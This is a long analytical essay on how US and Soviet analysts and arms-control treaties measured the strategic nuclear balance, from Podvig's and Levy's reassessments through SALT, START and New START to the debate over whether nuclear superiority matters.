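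Changing the CEP from 250 metres to 375 in Bunn and Tsipis's original attack lowers the share of silos destroyed from 72 percent to about 47. This correction reduces the share nearly as much as all five of their uncertainties together. Podvig's own model assumes a weaker silo, of 1,500 psi, and a higher reliability of 85 percent, and it ignores fratricide, all of which help the attacker. With the American figures for accuracy and yield, its results agree with the intelligence estimates, so the disagreement comes from those figures and not from the method. In 1981 the agencies reported that the Soviets could already destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman silos. Podvig found that the Soviet force barely reached that level in 1991, after it received missiles with a CEP of 220 metres, which the Soviet government did not decide to develop until 1983.

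He concludes that the window of vulnerability did not exist and that the Soviet force could never have destroyed most of the Minutemen. The second claim seems too strong, since 75 percent in 1991 is most of them. Putting his assumptions into the kill-probability formula also gives roughly 55 percent for the improved missiles of the early 1980s. Losing 55 percent would have been serious, but it is far less than 90 percent, and the Soviets had no good reason to expect even that much in a real attack.

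American analysts made a similar mistake about Soviet silos. They estimated that these could withstand 5,000 psi, and some estimates went as high as 25,000. The records for 1979 show this:

| Strength of silo | Number of Soviet silos |
|---|---|
| 1,500 psi | 334 |
| 900 psi | 284 |
| 450 psi | 200 |
| 30–150 psi | 580 |

The weakest 580 were 41 percent of the total, and the proportion had not changed by 1985. In 1978, American intelligence calculated that about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike. Podvig uses the Soviet figures to estimate that about 300 would have survived in 1979, and he expects the number to have fallen as American missiles improved.

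The two errors reinforced each other in calculations of residual throw-weight. Overestimating Soviet accuracy made the American force look too small after a Soviet strike, and overestimating the hardness of Soviet silos made the Soviet force look too large after an American one. The second error was about as big as the first. A given warhead has less than half the lethal area against a silo hardened to 5,000 psi that it has against one hardened to 1,500 psi. The intelligence agencies began using residual measures in 1976 or 1977 and dropped them from their estimates in 1981.

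Podvig also thinks the Soviets were not even trying to build a force that could destroy Minuteman, because most of their effort went into surviving an attack. They strengthened silos, protected electronics against radiation and developed mobile missiles. They planned to have 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads and stay at that level through the 1980s, while American analysts in 1981–82 projected about 10,000 by 1988. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, since a country planning to strike first would also want its remaining missiles to survive. The Soviet guided warhead is stronger evidence. The warhead used radar to steer towards its target at the end of its flight, which would have greatly improved accuracy. The Soviets tested it from 1978 to 1980 and then shelved it. They resumed work on a new version in 1984 but never deployed it.

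## How the Soviet side measured the balance

Soviet officers compared the two arsenals with a ratio called the correlation of nuclear forces. They divided Soviet strength by American strength, so a result above 1 meant that the Soviet Union was ahead. Soviet politicians used "correlation of forces" more broadly, to include economic and political strength as well.

In *Soviet Strategic Nuclear Measures of Effectiveness*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Levy (1992) reconstructed these ratios from limited evidence in Soviet military publications. Only one available article, which General I. I. Anureyev published in the General Staff's journal *Military Thought* in 1967, was mainly about calculating the nuclear ratio. Nearly all the other sources dated from the 1960s and 1970s. Levy warned that nobody outside the General Staff knew exactly how it did its calculations.

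Soviet writers put more weight on helping commanders during a war than American officials did, who mostly used their measures to argue about budgets and treaties. A commander would calculate the ratio before the fighting and again after the first strikes, then choose the next targets to improve it. The formula therefore had to be simple enough to work out quickly. The Soviet writers also knew that a good ratio did not guarantee victory. A 1969 Soviet article pointed out that the United States had far more weapons than its opponents in Vietnam and was still at an impasse after six years.

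### The four ratios

Levy found four versions of the Soviet measure. The oldest, the quantitative ratio, divides the number of Soviet warheads by the number of American ones, so it compares the same totals as the American measure, which counts warheads.

The equivalent-TNT ratio takes account of yield. With the yield Y of each warhead in megatons, it is:

sum of Y^(2/3) for Soviet warheads ÷ sum of Y^(2/3) for American warheads

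The Soviet rule is equivalent megatonnage without the CIA's discount for warheads above one megaton. A 20-megaton SS-9 warhead counts as 7.4 equivalent megatons under the Soviet rule and 4.5 under the CIA's, so the Soviet rule gives more weight to large Soviet missiles.

Anureyev added two factors for the launchers:

sum of (Q × S × P) for Soviet launchers ÷ sum of (Q × S × P) for American launchers

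Q is the equivalent TNT on one type of missile or bomber, S is the chance that the launcher survives on the ground, and P is the chance that it gets through the enemy's defences. (Anureyev's own notation is longer, but Levy notes that it reduces to this.)

For example, suppose the Soviet Union has ten SS-9s with 20-megaton warheads. The United States has 20 Minuteman IIIs, each with three 200-kiloton warheads, and five B-52s, each with four one-megaton bombs. Levy, following two cases in Anureyev's article, assumed that the side that strikes first keeps 80 percent of its launchers and the other side keeps 40 percent. All the missiles get through, but only 70 percent of the bombers do.

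| Ratio | Soviet score | American score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 10 | 80 | 0.13 |
| Equivalent TNT | 73.7 | 40.5 | 1.8 |
| Anureyev, Soviet Union strikes first | 58.9 | 13.8 | 4.3 |
| Anureyev, United States strikes first | 29.5 | 27.6 | 1.1 |

The Soviet Union trails by 8 to 1 in warheads but leads on every other measure. Its lead by Anureyev's ratio is four times as large if it strikes first.

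For the real forces, the date of parity also depended on the measure. Using Western estimates, Levy dated parity to 1984 in warheads and to 1972 in equivalent TNT. By Anureyev's ratio, parity came in 1966 if the Soviet Union struck first and in 1984 if the United States did. The dates from Anureyev's ratio depend heavily on the survival rates, which were only illustrative. Levy used the same rates for submarines as for silos, so the ratio does not reflect the protection the United States gained by hiding missiles at sea.

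Anureyev's ratio is partly a dynamic measure, because it allows for a first strike. It also includes air defence, which the CIA left out of its 1976 comparison. But it does not assign warheads to targets, so it cannot show how many silos an attack would destroy. Four Soviet officers complained in *Military Thought* in 1968 that its simplicity was "illusory". The chance of surviving on the ground depends on how quickly crews can launch, how well the launchers are protected and how much the enemy knows about their location, and each of these needs its own model.

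The destruction-potential ratio deals with the targets. Vice Admiral V. Babiy and Captain N. Volgin printed it in the Soviet *Naval Digest* in 1980:

sum of (n × u) for Soviet weapons ÷ sum of (n × u) for American weapons

Here n is the number of weapons of one type, and u is the expected number of destructive hits, or of destroyed targets, from one of them. The article did not explain how to calculate u in this formula, so Levy worked it out by matching another equation in the article to an American one:

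u = 0.69 × (LR/CEP)²

LR is the lethal radius against the chosen target. For silos of equal strength, u is therefore proportional to the K factor. On Levy's reading, the Soviet measure for an attack on silos was the American K factor in different units, and it had the same fault of giving a force credit for destroying one silo many times over. If Babiy and Volgin meant the number of targets destroyed, no single warhead could count for more than 1, and the fault would be smaller.

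With the miss distances used earlier, the ten SS-9s score only 0.9 against the 20 Minuteman IIIs, compared with 3.6 in equivalent TNT.

None of the four ratios includes throw-weight, the measure that most worried Schlesinger and Nitze. Soviet texts did include the effect of nuclear strikes on the conventional war, and gave formulas for converting a nuclear weapon's TNT equivalent into the number of conventional targets it would destroy. American analysts usually left this effect out and modeled the two kinds of war separately.

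### What the General Staff probably used

Levy concluded that destruction potential was probably the General Staff's main measure by the end of the Cold War, and that officers still used the plain warhead ratio because it was simple and familiar. The evidence is uneven:

| Ratio | What Soviet texts contain | What Levy inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | Descriptions of it as the original method, and a remark in 1980 that the wish to use older methods was natural | It was still in use, but was not the main measure |
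| Equivalent TNT | Scores for single warheads; no text prints the ratio for whole forces | Planners used the ratio before 1967 |
| Anureyev | The formula and worked cases | It set the pattern for later measures, though perhaps nobody used it as written |
| Destruction potential | The general formula, with criticism that implies people were using it | The meaning of u, and that this was the main measure |

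One of Levy's arguments against equivalent TNT is weak. Levy reasoned that planners who cared most about equivalent TNT would have raised the average score of a Soviet ICBM warhead, but the average fell from 2.4 in 1974 to 0.82 in 1980. Such planners would have cared about the total score, however, and MIRVs can raise the total while lowering the average. Using Levy's yields, replacing a single-warhead SS-11 with a six-warhead SS-19 cuts the score per warhead by a third but quadruples the missile's score.

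Levy also tested the ratios against a Soviet claim, published in 1987, that the two countries had reached parity in the early 1970s and kept it through the decade. The quantitative, equivalent-TNT and Anureyev ratios all fail to fit the claim, and Levy did not have the data to calculate destruction potential. A count of launchers, which Levy did not try, fits better, since the Soviet Union had as many as the United States in 1972 and 22 percent more in 1976. However, a public statement about parity is weak evidence of what the General Staff was calculating.

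There is stronger evidence that calculations of some kind affected Soviet policy. Sergei Akhromeyev, a former chief of the General Staff, wrote in 1990 that in the mid-1960s some people worried that the missile forces had grown too much and the air force too little. Calculations then showed that changing the mix would cost more than improving the existing forces. He did not say which formula the planners used.

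### What Soviet negotiators wanted to count

Levy also did not know which weapons the General Staff counted in its ratios. Soviet diplomats were much more open about which weapons they wanted a treaty to count. The Soviet ambassador Roland Timerbaev recalled, in an account published by the PIR Center (2024), a Russian research institute, that the two governments began the SALT talks without agreeing on their scope. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber*, the Soviets said in 1969 that a weapon was strategic if it could hit the other country's homeland, wherever it was launched from.

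The rule was the same for both countries, but geography made it one-sided. It would have counted American forward-based systems, chiefly shorter-range bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers. It would have left out Soviet intermediate-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, because they could not reach the United States (Russian Life, 2007). The Soviet Union had no similar bases near American territory because its allies were its neighbours, whereas the United States had promised to defend allies overseas.

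The Americans wanted to count only intercontinental forces. They replied that their forward-based aircraft were there to counter Soviet medium-range missiles and bombers aimed at America's allies, so it would be unfair to count the aircraft but not the Soviet weapons. Both sides had a point. An aircraft based in England could destroy a Soviet city just as a Minuteman missile could, but the Soviet rule excluded missiles aimed at Bonn, even though a threat to an ally also concerned the United States.

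In the autumn of 1972, according to the OSD Historical Office, American officials considered demanding that any limit on forward-based systems also cover the equivalent Soviet weapons. Kissinger thought making this demand would mean accepting that SALT should deal with "fringe systems". The officials also considered promising not to build up these forces and offering some token concessions. In the end, Nixon gave instructions to put off the subject until the two countries had agreed on intercontinental forces.

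The Americans also had a practical reason to avoid it. In minutes released by the CIA, Admiral Thomas Moorer warned that if they conceded, they would have an argument with the Russians whenever they sent a carrier into the Mediterranean or moved their aircraft. Forward-based aircraft, unlike silos, could be moved, so their number could change in a week.

### Equal security

The Soviets defended their position with the principle of "equal security", by which they meant that a fair agreement had to take account of all the nuclear forces each country faced, including those of Britain and France. The Americans wanted equal numbers for the two superpowers. The two governments' 1972 statement of principles, reproduced by the United Nations, referred to security interests "based on the principle of equality", which each side could interpret in its own way.

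China made the principle harder to apply. It was a hostile nuclear power on the Soviet border, and Soviet references to "third countries" could include it. But it was not an American ally, and Kissinger told Brezhnev in 1974 that the United States might use its oldest launchers against China. When the Soviets asked for extra launchers in 1972 and 1974, they cited only America's allies.

The Soviet side counted the NATO allies' missile submarines together with the American ones. *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America* (1972), published by the Federation of American Scientists, includes a statement that Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, made nine days before the signing. He said that the United States and its NATO allies could have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers, of which 41 submarines and 656 launchers were American. That leaves 144 launchers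 for the allies. If the allies built more submarines than they already had or were building, he said, the Soviet Union could build more too.

Adding the 144 launchers to the American side changes the totals as follows. The figures for all launchers are Norris and Cochran's, and the 1976 line assumes the allied force stayed the same size.

| | Soviet Union | United States | Soviet lead | Soviet lead with allies counted |
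|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine launchers, starting level in 1972 | 740 | 656 | 84 | −60 |
| Submarine launchers, maximum under the agreement | 950 | 710 | 240 | 96 |
| All launchers, end of 1972 | 2,207 | 2,167 | 40 | −104 |
| All launchers, end of 1976 | 2,545 | 2,092 | 453 | 309 |

If the forces of US allies are counted, the Soviet Union was behind in 1972 but ahead in 1976. Another 309 forward-based aircraft would have been needed to cancel the 1976 lead, and counting Soviet medium-range missiles and bombers would have restored it.

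The table also shows why the two ideas of equality were incompatible. If the Soviet Union matched only the United States, it would have 144 fewer launchers than the United States and its allies combined, and if it matched the combined total, it would have 144 more than the United States.

Semenov said that the higher Soviet ceiling on submarines only partly made up for the imbalance, because American submarines could also use bases abroad. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, rejected his reasoning, and both men repeated their statements on the day of the signing. The Americans instead explained the unequal ceilings by pointing to their own lead in technology.

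Brezhnev tried again before the 1974 Vladivostok summit. He wanted limits of 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States until 1985, because of the allied submarine missiles, according to Kissinger's briefing for Ford (attached to a note by his adviser Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State*). The lower American limit would have had almost no effect on American weapons programmes in the near term. Kissinger was more concerned about how unequal numbers would look, and about accepting the principle that allied forces counted.

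At the summit, according to the Office of the Historian, Brezhnev complained that the Americans said France was out of NATO, though French missiles could reach the Soviet Union but not the United States. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said that people at home would ask about the American fleet in the Mediterranean and the submarines in European ports. These complaints were as much public as military, and they do not show that the General Staff counted the same weapons in its own ratios.

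Brezhnev had already agreed with Kissinger in Moscow to leave forward-based systems aside. Ford now offered to give up the submarine base at Rota in Spain in the mid-1980s, and Brezhnev accepted equal ceilings that counted neither forward-based aircraft nor allied missiles. He proposed announcing that the final treaty would rest on "the principle of equal security".

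## How treaties chose what to count

The two governments agreed at Vladivostok to count launchers. Over the next 36 years, American and Soviet (later Russian) negotiators gradually moved to counting warheads.

A treaty unit has to satisfy more people than a unit in an intelligence report. It has to matter militarily, or a country can keep to the limit while its force becomes more dangerous, as both countries did by adding MIRVs after 1972. Each side has to be able to check the other's count. Both governments also have to accept what they would give up, usually weapons they already own or have planned.

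Military importance and ease of checking tend to conflict. Anyone with a satellite can count silos, but the total says little about what the missiles could destroy. Accuracy says much more, but it depends on guidance equipment inside the missile, and even analysts who watched the Soviet tests had misjudged it. No treaty from SALT I to New START limits accuracy. (Proposals to limit AI by counting computing power start from the same problem, since chips are easier to count than capabilities.)

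The effect of a limit depends on its level as well as its unit. In 1972, according to the OSD Historical Office, American officials considered equal ceilings of about 2,500, 2,200 and 1,500 launchers. The Soviets already had about 2,500, so that level would have been the easiest to negotiate. A ceiling of 2,200, the American level, would have required them to give up missiles, which Kissinger doubted they would do. He thought 1,500 might improve the strategic balance, but the officials had not worked it out well enough to propose it. The Vladivostok ceiling was 2,400, and Doty pointed out that the agreed numbers left room for most of the weapons both countries were planning.

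### SALT II and the type rule

The Vladivostok agreement limited missiles with MIRVs, but nobody had settled how to tell which missiles had them. A year later, the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), an American working paper, still listed this as an open question. The treaty Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *1979 SALT II* (1979), resolved this with a rule based on missile type.

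If a country had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more separately targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if some carried a single warhead. Every launcher of a type developed for such missiles counted too. The Americans no longer needed to know what was in a particular silo, only what the Soviets had tested, and they could follow the tests from outside the country.

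The rule overcounted by design. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine, silos for the MIRVed SS-19 looked much like silos for the single-warhead SS-11, so the Soviets agreed to count all of them as MIRVed. The SS-11 silos therefore used up part of the Soviet quota for MIRVed missiles.

| What SALT II limited | Ceiling for each country |
|---|---|
| All launchers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 |
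| MIRVed missile launchers plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| MIRVed missile launchers | 1,200 |
| MIRVed ICBM launchers | 820 |

SALT II also capped the number of warheads on each existing type of ICBM at the highest number tested on that type. The cap was four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. The Minuteman III had been flight-tested with seven, but the United States undertook to deploy no more than three. To stop countries from getting around the caps, negotiators counted the release manoeuvres a missile made in a test as well as the warheads it released. A missile that performed 12 release manoeuvres would have broken a cap of ten, even if it released no warheads.

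These caps partly substituted for the throw-weight limit that Schlesinger had wanted. At the Minuteman III's weight per warhead, an SS-18 could have carried 23 warheads, so the missiles in the 308 Soviet SS-18 launchers could have carried about 7,100. The cap limited them to 3,080.

The treaty still allowed the Soviet Union far more ICBM warheads. With 308 SS-18s and 512 SS-19s, it could have had 6,152 warheads on its 820 MIRVed ICBMs. The same number of Minuteman IIIs would have carried 2,460. The United States could narrow the gap only with a new missile. The treaty allowed each country one new type of light ICBM with up to ten warheads, and the American one became the MX. The rules on heavy ICBMs also favoured the Soviets. The treaty defined these as missiles bigger than the SS-19 and banned new launchers for them, so the Soviet Union kept its 308 SS-18s and the United States could not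 build any heavy ICBMs.

The Americans did better on bombers. A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft whose range and warhead can't be reliably judged by looking at it, so the negotiators counted the bombers that could carry long-range ones. A country with 1,200 MIRVed missiles could add 120 of these bombers before reaching the combined ceiling of 1,320. If each bomber carried 20 cruise missiles, the most the treaty allowed on a B-52, the 2,400 cruise missiles would add only 120 to the country's total.

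SALT II never entered into force, because Carter asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would avoid undercutting it. Norris and Cochran count 818 Soviet MIRVed ICBMs for the end of 1985, two below the treaty's ceiling. This suggests the limit had some effect, though Soviet planners may have intended to stop at about that level anyway.

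### Reagan counts warheads

In May 1982 President Ronald Reagan proposed a new round of talks, renamed the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START). He wanted to limit warheads directly. Each country would keep no more than 5,000 warheads on its ballistic missiles, about a third fewer than it had, and no more than 2,500 of those could be on ICBMs. Each could have up to 850 missiles. A later phase would bring both countries' throw-weight below the American level.

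The limits were equal, but the cuts would have fallen mainly on Soviet land-based missiles. The United States had 2,144 ICBM warheads in 1976 and about the same number in 1982, already below the limit of 2,500. The Soviet Union had more than 5,000 and would have had to remove over half of them. The United States would also have had to retire many submarine warheads, but it could have kept the structure of its force. To use their full allowance, the Soviets would have had to put half their warheads on submarines, most of which stayed in port. The warhead limits also left out bombers, where the United States was ahead.

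ICBMs were singled out because they were best suited to a surprise attack on silos. But the limit on missiles worked against that purpose, because it would have made each missile a more valuable target. Five thousand warheads on 850 missiles comes to nearly six per missile, compared with four in the American force of 1976. The Scowcroft commission made a similar criticism in 1983 and recommended small missiles with one warhead each. The administration then relaxed the limit of 850.

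Brezhnev called the proposal one-sided and suggested a freeze. His negotiators then offered a cut to 1,800 launchers, including bombers, if the United States put no new medium-range missiles in Europe. They had returned to counting launchers, as in SALT, so a large Soviet missile counted the same as a small American one. They also revived the old argument about forward-based systems.

Critics in the United States said that Reagan's proposals were designed to fail. Pietrzyk (1986), in *The Decline of Arms Control*, an undergraduate thesis written during the dispute, found some truth in the charge that they were "blatantly non-negotiable". He thought it was a poor explanation for the state of arms control, since SALT had collapsed before Reagan took office. He was right about SALT, but its collapse doesn't explain why anyone expected the Soviets to accept the 1982 terms. They would have lost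 most of their strongest force in return for cuts in weapons that the Americans considered less threatening.

### Build-down and a common scale

In early 1983 two senators, William Cohen and Sam Nunn, suggested a way to avoid arguing over final totals. Under their proposal, which they called a build-down, each country could modernise its arsenal only if it retired two old warheads for every new one it deployed.

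Reagan adopted a version of it that October, with rates that depended on the weapon:

| New warhead | Old warheads to retire |
|---|---|
| On a MIRVed ICBM | 2 for each new one |
| On a submarine missile | 3 for every 2 new ones |
| On a single-warhead ICBM | 1 for each new one |

Deploying 100 MX missiles with a total of 1,000 warheads would have required the United States to retire 2,000 other warheads, almost as many as its whole ICBM force carried. The rates were meant to push both countries away from large MIRVed missiles in silos. The plan also required a minimum cut every year, so that a country could not avoid reductions by building nothing.

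An obvious weakness of the idea is that it treats all old warheads alike. A country could add an accurate new warhead by giving up two obsolete ones that it was about to scrap. The rule would also probably have burdened the Americans more at first, because the Soviet Union had recently finished replacing its ICBMs and the United States was about to start.

The administration also offered to trade the American advantage in bombers for the Soviet advantage in throw-weight. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general at RAND, and other analysts tried to make this trade possible by measuring missiles and bombers on one scale of destructive capacity. Both countries would then build down their totals on that scale as well as their warheads.

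The difficulty was deciding how many missiles a bomber should count for. By the CIA's payload method, a late-model B-52 counts for as much as nine Minuteman IIIs. By warheads, a B-52 with ten weapons counts for a little over three, and by launchers it counts for one. A discount for the bomber's slowness and for Soviet air defences would lower its value, but by an amount that depends on the kind of attack the analyst assumes. No physical measurement could determine this number, so the two governments would have had to bargain over it.

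The Soviets rejected the build-down. When the first new American missiles arrived in Europe at the end of 1983, the Soviets ended the START round without agreeing to another.

### START I combines the measures

The talks resumed in 1985. At Reykjavik the next year, Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted overall limits of 1,600 launchers and 6,000 warheads. The treaty took until July 1991, partly because the negotiators no longer relied on one unit. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* gives these limits for each country:

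| What START I limited | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 |
| Heavy ICBMs | 154 |
| All attributed warheads | 6,000 |
| Attributed warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,900 |
| Attributed warheads on heavy ICBMs | 1,540 |
| Attributed warheads on mobile ICBMs | 1,100 |
| Throw-weight of ballistic missiles | 3,600 tonnes |

An attributed warhead is one that the countries in a treaty assume is there. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains that the two countries still counted launchers. To get a warhead total, they assumed that each launcher held a missile, then multiplied the number of launchers for each missile type by the number of warheads agreed for that type. The agreed number was usually the largest that had been tested on that type. Inspectors could now examine the front end of a missile to confirm that it held no more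 than the agreed number, a check the Soviets had refused to allow in the first SALT talks.

For a new type of missile, throw-weight could set a minimum. The negotiators took 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight, divided it by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, and rounded down. Suppose a country tests a new missile with one 300-kilogram warhead, though it can lift 4,000 kilograms:

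0.4 × 4,000 ÷ 300 = 5.3

The missile counts as carrying five warheads. This rule addresses the old worry that a large missile with few warheads could later be loaded with many.

Most of the special limits favoured the United States. The ceiling of 154 heavy ICBMs halved the Soviet SS-18 force, while the United States had no heavy ICBMs to cut and no mobile ICBMs in service. The 308 SS-18s alone had about 2,700 tonnes of throw-weight, three quarters of the new 3,600-tonne ceiling. The United States would have needed more than 3,100 Minuteman IIIs to reach that ceiling, about twice the number of launchers it was allowed. Even so, the throw-weight ceiling was higher than the 2,950 tonnes Kissinger had once thought ideal.

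START gave the Soviets some better terms than Reagan's 1982 proposal had. It set no general limit on ICBM warheads, so they could keep well over 2,500 on land if they divided them among heavy, mobile and other missiles. It also counted warheads on bombers, which the 1982 proposal had left out, although it counted far fewer than the bombers could carry.

### What a bomber was worth

START I counted bombers with long-range cruise missiles at half their maximum load, up to a set number of aircraft. A B-52 carrying 20 of these missiles counted as ten warheads, as did each of the first 150 American bombers of this kind. Beyond 150, each counted for its full load. Soviet cruise-missile bombers could carry up to 16 and counted as eight, for up to 180 aircraft.

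Bombers without long-range cruise missiles got a much larger one. They counted as one warhead each, though they could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles. Under New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, every deployed nuclear bomber counts as one. The results for four sample weapons are these:

| | B-52 with 20 cruise missiles | B-52 with 16 bombs | Minuteman III with 3 warheads | SS-18 with 10 warheads |
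|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers under SALT II | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warheads under START I | 10 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Warheads under New START | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

START I (1991) counted as many warheads for a B-52 carrying cruise missiles as for an SS-18 missile, while New START (2010) counted a tenth as many, even though the bomber carried the same weapons.

The START I discounts could leave thousands of weapons uncounted. Suppose a country has 4,900 attributed warheads on missiles, 100 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each and 100 bombers with 16 bombs each. Its official total is 4,900 + 1,000 + 100 = 6,000, which is the treaty limit, but it could deliver 4,900 + 2,000 + 1,600 = 8,500.

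This suited the United States, which had relied more on bombers throughout the Cold War. The rule could also be defended on military grounds, because undercounting bomber weapons gives both countries a reason to move away from fast missiles, which are more useful in a surprise attack. Counting bombs so much lower than cruise missiles fits this argument less well, because a slow cruise missile is no better suited to surprise than a bomb. It makes more sense as an allowance for air defences, since an aircraft with bombs has to fly over its target, while one with cruise missiles can launch them from a distance.

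### New START counts what is there

The *New START Treaty* allows each country 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including empty launchers. It has no special limits on heavy missiles, mobile missiles, or throw-weight. The Congressional Research Service attributes this partly to less concern about Cold War models of a first strike, and partly to the United States' wish for flexibility in its own force.

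The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which came between the two treaties, limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. It did not define which warheads counted as deployed, so the two countries counted differently. The Americans included bomber weapons stored at bomber bases, while the Russians included no bomber weapons.

Under New START, each missile counts as the number of warheads actually on it. Each country declares its total. Up to ten times a year, the other can visit a base, receive a list of what each missile there carries, and choose one missile to check. If a country had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, one random check would have a 10 percent chance of detecting this, and ten checks would have a 65 percent chance. That may be enough to deter a government that cares about being caught.

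New START's count of the warheads actually on each missile measures the current force more accurately than attribution, but it ignores the potential to add more, which START I's rule was meant to capture. A Minuteman III carrying one warhead counts as one, even though it has room for three. The United States reduced its Minuteman IIIs to single warheads under New START and got credit for the reduction while keeping the larger capacity. The treaty also made it cheaper to remove from the count the silos that had held the MX until 2005, because the United States could disable them with gravel. Under START I, an empty silo counted as full until its owner blew it up or dug it out.

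Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so an inspector would find none aboard. Counting zero warheads per bomber would have been consistent, but it would have exempted bombers from the warhead limit. The negotiators instead counted each bomber as one warhead, a number the Congressional Research Service calls arbitrary.

New START counts each bomber as one warhead, which made the headline reductions hard to interpret. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement*, a critical commentary, argued that the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at all. The United States had 44 nuclear-capable B-52s and 16 B-2s at the time, which count as 60 warheads. If each B-52 carried 20 weapons and each B-2 carried 16, they would carry 1,136. Adding 1,490 missile warheads gives 2,626, more than the Moscow Treaty allowed under the American way of counting. The calculation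 shows what the rule permits and does not predict American plans. Russia could use the same loophole with its own bombers.

### The limits since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no legally binding limit on American or Russian strategic weapons has replaced it. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that Russia offered to keep to the main limits informally, but the United States did not reply before the treaty ran out. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When those six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries were not in talks and that Washington wanted a better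 agreement that included China.

A new treaty would reopen the question of what to count. During Donald Trump's first term, American officials wanted a treaty to cover all Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons, including short-range ones and new kinds that New START might not count. Many of these weapons are in storage, where satellites and missile inspections would not find them. In November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

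## Whether a lead on any measure mattered

The two governments bargained for decades over what to count because they assumed that a lead was worth having. Many scholars disagreed. James Goldgeier's introduction to *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable-10-25* (2019), a discussion of a book by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, describes it as a paradox that policymakers go on pursuing superiority while academic theorists hold that warhead numbers stop mattering once each side can retaliate after any attack. The argument still affects budgets. *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Cancian, 2025) describes a growing number of American experts, politicians and defence contractors who want more warheads than the current modernisation programme would provide. Buying that programme's weapons will already cost about $540 billion.

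### How a lead might help

The case against superiority starts from the secure second strike, the ability to destroy the enemy after absorbing an attack. If both countries have this ability, the one with more weapons would still lose its cities in a war, so its leaders have no more reason to risk war than the other side's. *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (Ruiz and Preble, 2026) also distinguishes deterrence, which means dissuading an opponent from acting, from compellence, which means forcing an opponent to change course or give something up. It argues that advocates of superiority expect weapons that can deter to compel as well.

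Some defenders of nuclear superiority argue that leaders and allies act on who seems to be ahead, whatever would happen in a war. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues instead from the damage each side expects in a war. He treats a crisis as a contest in which each side lets the risk of war rise until one gives way. The superior side expects to suffer less, so it can tolerate more risk and should outlast its opponent.

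Suppose a war would kill 100 million people in one country and 50 million in the other, and each government would accept an expected loss of one million lives to get its way. The first will run up to a 1 percent risk of war and the second up to 2 percent, so the second wins. But if the first country cares three times as much about the dispute, it will accept a 3 percent risk and win despite its weaker arsenal. So even if Kroenig is right about the mechanism, a modest difference in what is at stake could cancel a large nuclear advantage. It is also hard to imagine a leader in a crisis telling a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent one.

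### Kroenig's crises

Kroenig tested his theory on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1946 to 2001, taken from the International Crisis Behavior dataset, a standard academic catalogue. He split them into 26 pairs of opponents and entered each pair twice, once from each side, which gave 52 observations. For each, he recorded whether the state had more warheads than its opponent and whether it achieved its basic goals. By his count, states with more warheads achieved their goals 53 percent of the time, and states with fewer did so 15 percent of the time. In many crises neither side did. The relationship held when he controlled for conventional military strength.

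Two other political scientists, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), disputed this on the academic blog The Duck of Minerva. Their post, *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, compared the double entries to an exit poll that lists every voter twice, once as a vote for one candidate and once as a vote against the other. Kroenig (2013) replied in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* that entering each participant was standard practice, because both sides in a crisis can succeed, or neither. He added that the pattern was visible without the double entries: a superior state achieved its goals in 55 percent of the crises and an inferior one in 20 percent.

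Those percentages represent 11 crises and 4 crises. If no crisis is in both groups, tossing a coin for each of the 15 would give the superior side at least 11 about 6 percent of the time. This evidence is suggestive, but well short of the "unambiguously strong" correlation that Kroenig described.

Sechser and Fuhrmann also disagreed with Kroenig about whose warheads to count. They pointed out that the United States had nuclear superiority in the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 and still lost. But Kroenig also paired the Soviet Union with Britain and with France, which both had far fewer weapons, so he recorded the same crisis several times as a win for the superior side. Sechser and Fuhrmann thought this absurd, because the American arsenal protected both countries. When they included allies' weapons in each state's total, the effect of superiority disappeared.

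Kroenig defended counting each country's own warheads. During the Suez crisis of 1956, he noted, the United States pressed Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt while the Soviet leader threatened them with nuclear attack. Pooling allies' arsenals would credit Britain with American weapons even though Washington opposed what Britain was doing. Since he is right about Suez but his critics are right about Berlin, it would be sensible to pool arsenals only when the allies are on the same side of the dispute, though somebody would then have to judge each case. Kroenig also reported that his findings held after he removed every state with a nuclear-armed protector.

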